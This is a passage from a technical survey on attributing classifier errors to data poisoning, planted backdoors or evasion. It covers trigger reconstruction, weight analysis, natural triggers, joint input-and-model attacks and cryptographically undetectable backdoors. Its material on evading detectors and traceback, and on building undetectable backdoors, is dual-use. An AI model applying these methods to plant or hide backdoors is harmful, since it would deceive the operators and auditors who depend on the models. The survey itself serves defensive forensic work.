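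If the error persists after retraining, the removed examples may still have helped cause it. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) discusses cases in which the defender has found only part of the poison. Retraining without that part can fail to remove the backdoor because the new model learns the same trigger from the remaining poisoned examples. If two suppliers each contributed enough poison to plant the backdoor, it will survive the removal of either one's data alone, so testing each supplier separately would wrongly suggest that neither was responsible.

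*UTrace* measured a related problem for unlearning, using attacks that mislabelled part of a category. When the number of owners with poisoned data rose from one to four, unlearning still ranked the owners well, with its score falling only from 0.991 to 0.976 out of 1. But it identified just 1.59% of the owners with poisoned data, compared with 24.01% for UTrace's own method. An investigator using unlearning would have had a good ranking of the owners but no reliable cutoff for deciding which of them had poisoned data.

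When several suppliers are suspected, it helps to remove all the suspect data, check that the error is gone, and then add back one supplier's examples at a time. If the error returns with supplier A's data and also with supplier B's, each set was sufficient to cause it. If it returns only when both are present, the error required both sets. If the error persists after all the suspect data is removed, either some poison is still in the remaining data or the cause lies elsewhere.

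## Searching the model for a planted trigger

Many operators buy a finished model or adapt a public one to their own task, and never see the data it was trained on. The supplier may refuse to share the training set or may no longer have it. Traceback is then impossible, because it works by unlearning parts of that data. But the investigator still has the model, and any backdoor is in its parameters. The two main ways to look for one are trigger reconstruction, which searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor, and weight analysis, which searches the parameters for unusual statistics.

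### Reconstructing a trigger

A single pattern usually has to be large to make a clean model give photographs of every kind the same label, because it has to outweigh what each photograph shows. In a backdoored model, the planted trigger already has this effect, and attackers usually keep it small. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test based on this difference. The test requires the model and a set of correctly labelled images, which need not come from the training data.

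The method describes a possible trigger by a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Adding the trigger to an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta$$

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image stays as it was. For each label $t$, the method then looks for the smallest pattern that sends the images to that label:

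$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_x \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x'), t) + \lambda \sum_i |m_i|$$

The first term falls as the model assigns label $t$ to more of the altered images, and the second falls as the mask shrinks. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the final pattern produces label $t$ on more than 99% of the images. The sum of the mask values, $s_t$, is roughly the number of pixels that the pattern replaces.

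After repeating this for every label, the method checks whether any pattern is abnormally small. It gives each label an anomaly index:

$$a_t = \frac{|s_t - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. One extreme value hardly affects it. Multiplying MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. A label counts as infected if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

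Suppose a road-sign classifier has ten labels. The smallest patterns for nine of them cover 62, 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 88, 90 and 95 pixels, but the pattern for "Speed Limit 45" covers only 14. The median is 79 and the median absolute deviation is 9, so "Speed Limit 45" has an index of 65 / (1.4826 × 9), or about 4.9. The next smallest pattern, at 62 pixels, has an index of about 1.3.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, road signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models stayed below 2. For the four models with BadNets backdoors, the method found patterns that roughly resembled the attacker's trigger and appeared in the same place. The other two had Trojan backdoors, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. For these two, the reconstructed patterns were much smaller than the real trigger and appeared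 elsewhere in the image. One had a mask sum of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger.

A reconstructed pattern may therefore look nothing like the mark on a disputed photograph, even if both activate the same backdoor. Wang and colleagues compared neuron activity instead of appearance. They identified the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most strongly to the reconstructed pattern, then used the activity of those neurons to recognise images with the real trigger. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this check missed fewer than 2% of triggered images on the BadNets models, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojan models.

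An investigator can run the same check on the disputed input. If the input barely activates those neurons, the backdoor may be real but have played no part in this error. If the backdoor did cause the error, the wrong label should match the one that the reconstructed pattern produces.

### What the search misses

The method assumes that the trigger is small, works on most inputs and infects few labels. On 32 by 32 road-sign images, a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or about a fifth of the image, no longer stood out from the patterns for clean labels. For a face classifier with 1,283 labels, the limit was 39% of the image because its clean labels needed larger patterns. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors for more than 8 of the 43 road-sign labels, small patterns were no longer unusual enough for reliable detection.

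Finding a trigger that works only on certain kinds of image requires a separate search for each pair of original and target labels, which multiplies the computing time by the number of labels. Even the ordinary search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card for the 1,283 faces, and Wang and colleagues report up to 17 days for more complicated models.

Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing reconstruction methods look for a fixed arrangement of pixels, so they miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. Zhu, Ning and colleagues note that reconstruction methods also fail on triggerless poisoning, which leaves no trigger to reconstruct. An attacker can also use cryptography to build a backdoor that no efficient search will find. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence mainly against small, fixed triggers that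 work on most inputs.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis checks a model for poisoning using only its weights, without running it on any input. The analyst summarises each layer's weights with numbers such as the largest value, the average and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. The analyst then trains a second classifier, often a random forest, to tell clean models from poisoned ones by these numbers. Summaries are more useful than raw weights because shuffling a layer's neurons, along with their connections, changes the positions of the weights but not the model's behaviour.

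*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports how well this search works. It is the final report of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. In each round, teams built detectors and ran them on models, and the organisers kept secret which models contained a trigger.

One weight-analysis method had an AUC of 0.95 or more in five of seven rounds. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was only 0.75 for models that locate objects in images and 0.72 in one of the three malware rounds. In most rounds, the method took less than an hour to check all the models.

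The second classifier needs many models that the analyst already knows to be clean or poisoned. In TrojAI's second round, the organisers released 552 of each for teams to learn from. An investigator with one suspect model would have to train a comparable collection with the same design and task, and guess what kind of backdoor to plant. Without the original training data, the new models would also differ from the suspect for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

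Model size is another difficulty. Reese and colleagues found that the second classifier's accuracy fell as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They attribute this to a large network's ability to spread a backdoor over many small changes, none of which stands out. They caution that other factors may contribute, since larger models also give the second classifier more numbers to learn from.

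Finding a backdoor by analyzing a model's weights is much easier if the model was adapted from a public one, because the analyst can subtract the original weights and study only what changed. But even a correct result does not reveal the trigger, so the analyst cannot compare it with the disputed input to connect the backdoor to a particular error.

### What an abnormally small pattern proves

Reports of a Neural Cleanse result can overstate its certainty. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes any model with an anomaly index above 2 as more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor. In their method section, Wang and colleagues say only that a label with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier, although in their results section they also treat an index above 3 as a 99.7% probability that the model is infected.

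These percentages come from the bell curve and describe how rarely an ordinary label would lie so far from the median, not the probability that someone planted a backdoor. If sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean labels would fall below the lower limit, so a scan of 43 independent clean labels would have about a 63% chance of flagging at least one. Wang and colleagues' clean models were flagged less often than this, which suggests that the sizes do not follow a bell curve and that the percentages have little basis. Even so, their scan of the backdoored face model flagged 23 clean labels along with the infected one.

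An investigator has an advantage over someone scanning a model at random, because they already know the suspect label from the misclassification. On the same bell-curve assumption, the chance that this one label is an outlier in a clean model is only 2.3%. That figure is probably too low, because labels that are easy to reach receive more benign errors and more evasion attacks, so the wrong label in a real event is more likely than average to have a small pattern.

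### Triggers that nobody planted

Reconstructing a trigger uses nearly the same formula as computing an adversarial patch. Both methods adjust part of an image until the model gives a wrong label, and neither formula includes the training data. The search would therefore return some pattern for every label even if nobody had poisoned the model, and the only evidence of a backdoor is that one pattern is unusually small. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a failure on a CIFAR-10 model, where Neural Cleanse produced a nearly perfect trigger for "airplane" that itself looked like an airplane, even though nobody had poisoned that category.

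In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural counterparts of known backdoor attacks in 56 downloaded models that they considered clean, mostly image and language classifiers. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single label. The planted patch they used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the result for 90% of the test samples.

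The total of 315 counts some cases generously. One kind of trigger replaces half the image with part of a picture from another category, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that its near-perfect success is unsurprising. Neural Cleanse found only 24 of the natural backdoors, all of them patches. That number better indicates how often an ordinary scan would be misled, but it still shows that a scan can find convincing triggers in clean models.

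STRIP, the test that blends an input with other images, did not reliably catch these natural triggers either. For patches that worked on all categories, it missed at least 20% of the triggered images on 17 of 20 ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues explain that a natural trigger consists of features the model also uses for ordinary images, so blending can obscure it. If the label varies across blends, the cause may therefore be a natural backdoor, evasion or a benign error.

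The same study suggests checking where a reconstructed pattern came from by trying it on other models. Tao and colleagues built natural triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models, then tried them on five others with different designs. Most succeeded more than 70% of the time, although on some models one kind worked on only about half the images. Since the models shared little except their training data, the team concluded that the composition of the dataset was the main cause of the triggers.

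An investigator without the training data can therefore use a different public model as the clean twin, if it does the same task and was not trained on the same poisoned data. Tao and colleagues built their triggers to fool three models at once. A pattern computed from a single suspect model would probably transfer less well even if it were natural, so here too a pattern that fails on the twin is weaker evidence than one that works.

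### EX-RAY's attempt to tell them apart

The models in TrojAI's second round classified artificial traffic signs, some of which differed only in a small symbol. In one clean model, two categories were both blue octagons, and a scanner found a "trigger" that was the symbol from one of them. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in that round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

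EX-RAY takes a trigger that another scanner has found and asks whether it consists of the features that normally separate the two categories involved. Suppose the trigger turns category $V$ into category $T$. The method looks inside the network at one layer, where $g(x)$ is the list of activations, and $h$ is the rest of the network. It searches for the smallest set of neurons, marked by a mask $M$, whose activations it can swap between images of the two categories and so swap their labels:

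$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_V) + M\odot g(x_T)\big) = T$$

$$h\big(M\odot g(x_V) + (1-M)\odot g(x_T)\big) = V$$

The method then finds a second mask in the same way, using images of $V$ with and without the trigger. If the two masks overlap enough, the trigger mostly consists of ordinary differences between the categories, and EX-RAY classifies it as natural. In an ImageNet example, a small patch resembling the eye and beak of a junco made a clean model label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos. The patch works without any poisoning because the model relies on those features to tell the two birds apart.

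Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY with Neural Cleanse and with ABS, a scanner that examines individual neurons to find likely target labels before reconstructing a trigger. The last column below gives the share of backdoored models flagged divided by the share of clean models flagged. A positive result should multiply the odds that a model has a planted backdoor by this ratio.

| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Odds multiplied by |
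|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 180 of 252 | 332 of 552 | 1.2 |
| Neural Cleanse with EX-RAY | 127 of 252 | 73 of 552 | 3.8 |
| ABS | 254 of 276 | 218 of 552 | 2.3 |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 198 of 276 | 19 of 552 | 21 |

On these models, a positive result from Neural Cleanse alone was almost worthless. ABS with EX-RAY gave much stronger evidence, but it missed more than a quarter of the planted triggers. Liu and colleagues chose the maximum trigger size for ABS after studying its results on the same models, so the last row may somewhat overstate its performance. An investigator who uses such a scanner should measure its false alarms on clean models for a similar task, because it would probably raise fewer of them when the categories look more distinct.

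EX-RAY can produce both false positives and false negatives. In one clean model, two signs were so alike that an arbitrary scatter of pixels made the model classify one as the other. The scatter did not resemble the real difference between the signs, so EX-RAY classified it as a planted trigger. In a backdoored model, the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, and the two signs differed mainly in border color, one red and the other white. EX-RAY therefore classified the trigger as a natural difference.

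An attacker can also train a backdoor so that triggered images produce nearly the same activations as genuine images of the target category. Liu and colleagues tried this and adjusted EX-RAY to still detect the backdoored model. At the highest attack strength that left the model usable, the adjusted scanner flagged 65% of clean models. The attack also reduced the model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which an operator might notice.

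### Clean models that fooled most detectors

One scanner's mistakes might reflect its own design, so Reese and colleagues looked for clean models that many teams had misjudged. They took each team's best detector, excluding those that performed too poorly, and counted the clean models that at least half of the detectors got wrong. Over 12 rounds, they found 126 such models out of 1,730, about 7%. The share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds.

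This 7% measures how often independent teams made the same mistake, not the false-alarm rate of any one detector. Agreement among scanners is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because three scanners that all look for small patterns may all find the same natural one.

In the second round, only 2 of the 72 clean test models fell into this group, although Liu and colleagues had reported natural backdoors in up to 40% of the models released for training. The figures probably differ because the 40% reflects what a scanner can find before filtering, while the later count uses each team's best detector. Some of those detectors used methods, including EX-RAY, to remove false alarms.

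Reese and colleagues then compared the misjudged models with the other clean models. The misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training. In the fourth round, its strength was the only setting that differed significantly. In the fifth, which used models that judge the tone of product reviews, several other settings differed too. Half of the misjudged models were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used.

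The link with adversarial training did not appear in every round, and many models with equally strong adversarial training caused no trouble. Liu and colleagues' results even suggest the opposite, since ABS raised fewer false alarms in the third round, when the organisers introduced adversarial training to suppress natural triggers, than in the second. But the rounds also differed in other ways, so neither finding establishes how adversarial training affects a scan. An operator who hardened a model against evasion should not assume that the hardening explains a positive result or makes it more reliable.

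The researchers attacked the image models from the eleventh round to find out whether clean models contained patterns as effective as planted triggers. These models classified traffic signs and had varying amounts of adversarial training. For each model, they computed patches of three sizes, placing some on the sign and others in the background. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, about as much as the planted triggers did.

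Success rates were similar for clean and poisoned models, except that small patches on the sign worked more than 80% of the time on some poisoned models. Of those patches that started from a category with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as the trigger. Most of the recovered patches also looked like the planted trigger, so the search for an adversarial patch had found the backdoor by accident.

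Apart from these recovered triggers, no small patch on a sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. (The report's own sentence on the 80% limit seems to reverse this exception, since the recovered triggers were the ones that exceeded it.) Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack and that natural weaknesses did not distort the competition's scores.

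The result is encouraging, but the case was unusually favourable. Only one clean model in the eleventh round had fooled at least half of the detectors, so the experiment was a weak test of whether natural patterns cause false alarms. Tao and colleagues also found natural patches with success rates of 76% to 96% on 20 ordinary CIFAR-10 models. A limit of 80% would have misclassified many of these models as poisoned. An investigator can use a pattern's success rate as evidence only after measuring how well the best natural patterns work on comparable clean models.

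### When a trigger is just another feature

More accurate scanners might solve some of these problems, but *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* argues that part of the difficulty is unavoidable. For example, an attacker can paste hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, which makes a model trained on those pictures more likely to label any picture with a hat as "cat". The attacker doesn't change the labels, so they are all still correct.

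An attacker who edits photographs of cats could produce the same training set as people who photograph their cats in costume. The same training procedure would then produce the same model, so any test that examines only the data and the model must give the same result in both cases. The test will therefore either miss the attack or report one that never happened.

The tennis ball, a natural trigger in ImageNet, works without any edits to the dataset, and an attacker can exploit it as well as a planted trigger. Telling natural triggers from planted ones therefore requires an assumption about the data or the attack.

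Every working method makes such an assumption. Neural Cleanse assumes that planted triggers are small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large. EX-RAY assumes that natural triggers resemble the ordinary differences between categories, which fits a junco's beak but might not fit an accidental association such as cows with grass. These assumptions are often reasonable, and a plain yellow square that appears in no ordinary photograph is still suspicious. The argument only rules out a test that works for every possible dataset, so a test could still work for many real ones.

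*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* proposes its own assumption: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To define strength, let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average score for the given label on examples with feature $\phi$ after training on exactly $k$ other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

A successful backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned examples. With none, the trigger should have no effect on the model's output, and with all of them, it should determine the output, so the score has to rise steeply somewhere in between. The paper argues that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to prefer removing the planted one. That is sensible for someone who wants a safe model, but it does not help to assign blame, because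 the stronger feature might be one that nobody planted.

The paper tested the assumption on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each on random parts of the data. In seven versions, the estimated strengths separated poisoned examples from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, where the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, the AUC was 0.61. The models had learned the trigger so well from half of the data that another poisoned example made no difference, so the measured strength was almost zero. When the models trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.99.

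The assumption therefore holds when the trigger outweighs natural features and the measurement is made at a point where the model is still learning the trigger. These tests used the true list of poisoned examples to measure the trigger's strength. A practical search without this list was less accurate, with AUCs from 0.74 to 0.96. Removing the highest-scoring examples was still an effective defence, as the retrained models classified triggered images almost as accurately as clean ones. But the method takes an enormous amount of computing and needs the full training set, so an investigator who has only the model cannot use it.

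### Why provenance can settle the question

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor vulnerability by how the model behaves and treat its origin separately. In their account, a backdoor is planted if someone maliciously tampered with the data or the training. If the same model could also arise without tampering, only evidence about its history can show whether tampering occurred.

Provenance records can supply that evidence even when the data is missing. In the hat example, the photographer's original files might show the cats without hats, which would prove that someone added the hats later. An editing log might identify who added them. If the original files show the hats, the association is probably natural, although an attacker could have staged the photographs.

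Earlier versions of the model can also help the investigator find out who planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a public model, retrains it slightly to plant a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. The investigator can use a cryptographic hash to check whether the operator's copy matches the official release. If it does not, the investigator can try the reconstructed trigger on both. If the trigger works only on the copy, the backdoor must have been added in later changes, so the original developer is an unlikely suspect.

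Dates can also clear a supplier. If the pattern already worked on a model version that the developer finished before the supplier delivered any data, that data cannot have been necessary for the pattern to work. The investigator should confirm the date from a source that neither party controls, such as a public archive or a hash that a third party recorded at the time.

People can forge or lose records, and an honest supplier may pass on images that an attacker planted on the internet. Developers also routinely alter training images to make models more robust, so an edit does not prove malice. If the records are missing and the pattern could plausibly be natural, the investigator can report that the model responds to the pattern and that the disputed input contains it, but should leave open whether anyone planted it.

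## Attacks that combine the two causes or imitate one of them

An attacker who controls both the training and the later input can split the attack between them, so that each change is smaller than it would have to be alone. Tests that examine only the input or only the model may then find little. Other attackers poison a model to make evasion easier, or arrange an event so that the evidence implicates someone else.

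### Altering the input and the model together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, treat evasion and poisoning as two ways to reduce the same loss. Their attacker wants the model to give an input the wrong label $t$, and searches over the input $x$ and the parameters $\Theta$ at once:

$$\min_{x,\,\Theta}\; \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x), t) + \lambda\,\ell_f(x) + \nu\,\ell_s(\Theta)$$

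The fidelity loss $\ell_f$ measures how far the input has moved from the original. The specificity loss $\ell_s$ is the share of other inputs whose labels the altered model changes. The attacker sets $\lambda$ and $\nu$ according to which loss matters more. The attack is ordinary evasion if only the input changes, triggerless poisoning if only the model changes, and a backdoor if one alteration has to work on many inputs.

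Pang and colleagues alternated between running PGD on the input with the model fixed and retraining the model on its ordinary data mixed with copies of the altered input. The search typically converged in fewer than 20 rounds. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a 20-category part of ImageNet, road signs and photographs of skin lesions, with 1,000 target inputs from each. They report what each step needed as a fraction of what evasion or poisoning would need on its own.

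Combining a small input change with poisoning greatly reduced the poisoning's side effects, and accepting a few side effects greatly reduced the input change needed. On road signs, an input change only 5% as large as evasion needs cut the side effects by more than 48%. On CIFAR-10, accepting 10% of the usual side effects reduced the necessary input change by 37%. (The paper's sentence on CIFAR-10 mentions the specificity loss twice, but the 37% must refer to fidelity.) Poisoning alone had small side effects, lowering accuracy by only 0.27% on road signs and 3.83% on the ImageNet images.

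The paper explains this reduction geometrically. Poisoning pushes the boundary between two labels outward in a bump that covers the target input, which also changes the label of any other input inside the bump. If the attacker first moves the target input a fraction $z$ of the way to the boundary, the bump can be lower. Its volume shrinks much faster than its height, and for a shallow bump in $d$ dimensions only about $(1-z)^{(d+1)/2}$ of the volume remains. With $d = 50$ and $z = 0.1$, that is about 7%. The measured reductions were smaller, so the geometric explanation accounts for the direction of the effect better than its size.

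### When neither change is enough alone

On the skin images, Pang and colleagues limited each change to 20% of its usual cost. Evasion alone then gave the wrong label an average confidence of about 25%, and poisoning alone about 40%. Together they reached more than 80%. For a typical image, the labels might come out like this:

| | Clean model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | Correct | Correct |
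| Altered image | Correct | Wrong |

An investigator who restores the original image gets the correct label and may report evasion. Another who runs the altered image on a clean model also gets the correct label and may report poisoning. Both experiments are sound, but each shows only that one change was necessary. Neither change was sufficient alone, so the accurate finding is that the error required both, though this does not settle who is responsible.

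An ordinary backdoor produces the same four results, because a trigger has no effect on a clean model. Pasting the alteration onto other images helps to distinguish a backdoor from a joint attack, since a trigger should work on those images too, while a joint alteration made for one image should not. Without all four results, the evidence from a joint attack can look contradictory, because the image's failure to fool the clean twin suggests a trigger, but the alteration's lack of effect on other images suggests an adversarial example.

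Recording probabilities as well as labels shows how much each change contributed. Suppose the clean model assigns the wrong label a 5% probability on the original skin image. Altering only the image raises this to 25%, altering only the model raises it to 40%, and altering both raises it to 80%. If the two effects added up, the total would be 60%. The other 20 percentage points appear only when both changes are present, and no experiment can assign them to one of the two.

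Splitting the attack between the input and the model also helps the attacker avoid detection. On ImageNet, Pang and colleagues increased the input change from zero to 35% of what evasion needs. The detection rate rose from 17% to 53% for a detector of unusual inputs and fell from 63% to 44% for a detector of distorted models. On CIFAR-10, an intermediate setting limited three detectors to detection rates of 29%, 43% and 29%. The team also optimised a backdoor against Neural Cleanse and STRIP together. On road signs, this lowered the Neural Cleanse anomaly index by more than 2, enough to bring many models below the threshold. Combining the two detectors improved detection only slightly.

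Hardening the model afterwards did not reliably remove the weakness. After adversarial retraining of the poisoned skin classifier, ordinary PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the images prepared together with the model still succeeded nearly 80% of the time, even though the limit on the size of their changes was 30 times smaller. An operator who tested the retrained model only with standard attacks would think the defence had worked.

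### Poisoning that makes evasion easier

Some poisoning teaches the model no particular wrong answer. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Deferred Poisoning*, add a faint pattern to the training images, at most 3/255 per value, and keep the correct labels. The pattern leaves the loss on each image low but makes it rise steeply nearby. If an input moves by a small step $h$, the loss changes by about

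$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}^\top h + \tfrac{1}{2}\,h^\top H h$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. The poison aims to make $H$ large, so that a small step does more damage.

On a reduced version of ImageNet, one network was 72% accurate with or without the poison. But with the poison, the smallest change that DeepFool needed to fool it fell from 0.28% to 0.09% of the image's size. On CIFAR-10, poisoning lowered one network's accuracy from 89% to 75%, which an operator would probably notice, although the paper says that poisoned models perform normally on validation data.

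The attack also needs a large share of the data, so an attacker who is one of many data suppliers would achieve little. When He and colleagues poisoned 20% of CIFAR-10, the DeepFool measure fell only from 1.19% to 1.03%, and resistance to FGSM improved.

Suppose someone later fools such a model with a standard evasion tool. Tests of the input would indicate evasion, which is correct but incomplete. Traceback might well rule out poisoning, because no group of training examples trains the model to give this particular label. Shan and colleagues, who developed the method, did not test it on this kind of poison. The clean twin could mislead in the opposite direction, because the alteration may be too small to fool a normal model. The alteration would then fail on the twin and look like a trigger.

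A better test is to measure the smallest successful change for many ordinary images on both the suspect model and several clean twins. A large gap would show that the suspect model is unusually fragile, but not why. A moderate gap is weak evidence of deferred poisoning, because ordinary backdoors can also make a model more fragile. In results from He et al., a BadNets backdoor lowered the DeepFool measure from 1.19% to 0.80%, although they describe ordinary backdoors as leaving a model no more vulnerable.

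The poison can also cause errors on images that no attacker altered. On CIFAR-10 test images with random noise added, the clean network was 80% accurate and the poisoned one 45%. Someone who looked only at a grainy photograph would call such an error benign, even though an attacker had made it more likely.

*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) describes poison designed to defeat adversarial training, the usual defence against evasion. Networks trained on the poisoned data with two kinds of adversarial training still classified about 56% of unaltered images correctly, but their accuracy was only 1.7% and 0.7% under 20 steps of PGD. Records that the developer used adversarial training therefore do not prove that the model resisted evasion.

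### One image in two attacks

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, used adversarial examples as training data. They ran 250 steps of PGD on every CIFAR-10 training image against a cleanly trained network, changed each pixel value by at most 8/255 and kept the original labels. A new network trained on these images classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy was 94.56% after normal training and 90.52% after training on images with random noise of the same size.

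Fowl and colleagues altered the ImageNet training images in each category so that a network would classify them as another chosen category. Training on these images reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%. An altered picture of a dog can contain strong evidence for "cat", so the correct label "dog" has the effect of a wrong one. When they relabelled the images with the first network's wrong answers, new networks trained on them performed almost as well as networks trained on clean data.

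The same file can be used for both evasion and poisoning. Sending it to a deployed classifier is evasion. If the operator stores it, corrects its label and trains the next version on it, the file becomes poison. The investigator cannot tell from the pixels which happened, and so has to establish when the file arrived and whether the version that failed was trained on it.

A few such files would do little damage. Fowl and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned images did about as well as models trained on the clean images alone. Poisoning most of the data would ruin the whole model rather than cause a single puzzling error.

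Adversarial examples in a training set do not prove an attack. Developers add them for adversarial training. Fowl and colleagues propose that a social media company could also alter its users' photographs to stop others from training on them. In their face recognition test, altering the photographs lowered accuracy on the protected people from 86% to 8%.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

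A dishonest trainer can go further and hide a backdoor behind cryptography. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a client who pays a company to train a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. The company delivers a model $\tilde h$ and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite label:

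$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$$

Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the strength of this guarantee depends on what the auditor can see.

The method works for any model if the auditor can only submit inputs and read the labels. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The company adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature, which only the holder of the key can produce, and changes the label if it finds one. An auditor who reads the parameters might still notice the added component.

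A stronger version survives even if the auditor sees every parameter and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer of random weights $g_i$:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It picks the $g_i$ so that adding the key to any input shifts each $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ by almost exactly one half plus a whole number. A shift of half a cycle reverses a cosine's sign, so every term in the sum changes sign and the label flips.

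Distinguishing these weights from honestly generated random ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof assumes that those problems are hard. A similar construction for another type of one-hidden-layer network relies on sparse PCA being hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of the inputs.

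The proof also rules out an efficient test that reliably recognises robust models. If a training procedure always produced models without adversarial examples, the dishonest company could deliver a model that looked just like one of these but had an adversarial example for every input. Such a test would tell the two apart. An error on the company's model would look like ordinary evasion, with a slightly altered input, clean training data and unremarkable parameters.

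The result requires a dishonest trainer, so it does not cover a supplier who can only poison the data. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Their proof for fully visible models does not extend to deep networks trained in the usual way. It also covers only what an auditor can learn from the model before seeing an attack.

An actual attack may reveal much more. In the version based on cosines, the attacker adds the same key to every input. An investigator who has an altered input and its original can subtract the original to recover the key, then add the key to other inputs. If their labels also flip, but not on a twin model whose random numbers came from an independent source, the investigator has exposed the backdoor. This does not work for the signature version, because seeing altered inputs does not help anyone create new ones.

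A client can also prevent the cosine attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the trainer used them. Asking the trainer to disclose its random numbers is not enough, because the tampered numbers look like genuine ones. Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

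In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that the cosine backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples. An attack on such a model therefore doesn't prove that the attacker knew the key.

Their own backdoor works in deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed and whose later layers satisfy certain limits. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. The key allows a different kind of attack, in which two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can do this efficiently without the key, so such a pair would suggest that the trainer was responsible.

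Other researchers have extended the original idea. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses a cryptographic technique for scrambling programs, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. Two papers from May 2026, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, address already-trained image classifiers. An investigator should therefore not assume that the restriction to one hidden layer will last.

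### Hiding poison from traceback

Attackers who can only change the training data have to hide it from traceback, the search for the examples that an error depends on. Shan and colleagues tested their method against attackers who knew the training procedure, all the training data and how the method groups examples. These are the results for a Trojan backdoor in a face classifier:

| Countermeasure | Attack success | Traceback precision | Traceback recall |
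|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Making poisoned examples resemble clean ones | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Adding 10,000 images between the clean and poisoned groups | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Splitting the poison into two groups | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

Attempts to hide the poison mostly weakened the attack. Traceback groups examples by their effect on the model, so a poisoned example whose effect resembles a clean one's also does less of what the attacker wants. When the team moved the poison still closer to the clean data, the attack stopped working. Splitting the poison into two groups kept the attack strong, but the groups stayed close enough for traceback to find both.

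When one image contained two triggers, each with its own poison, precision and recall stayed above 98.4%. Even when attackers poisoned half of the data, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%. According to the paper, no countermeasure reduced performance by more than 4%, but this slightly understates the loss, because the extra images in the third row lowered precision by 5.7 percentage points.

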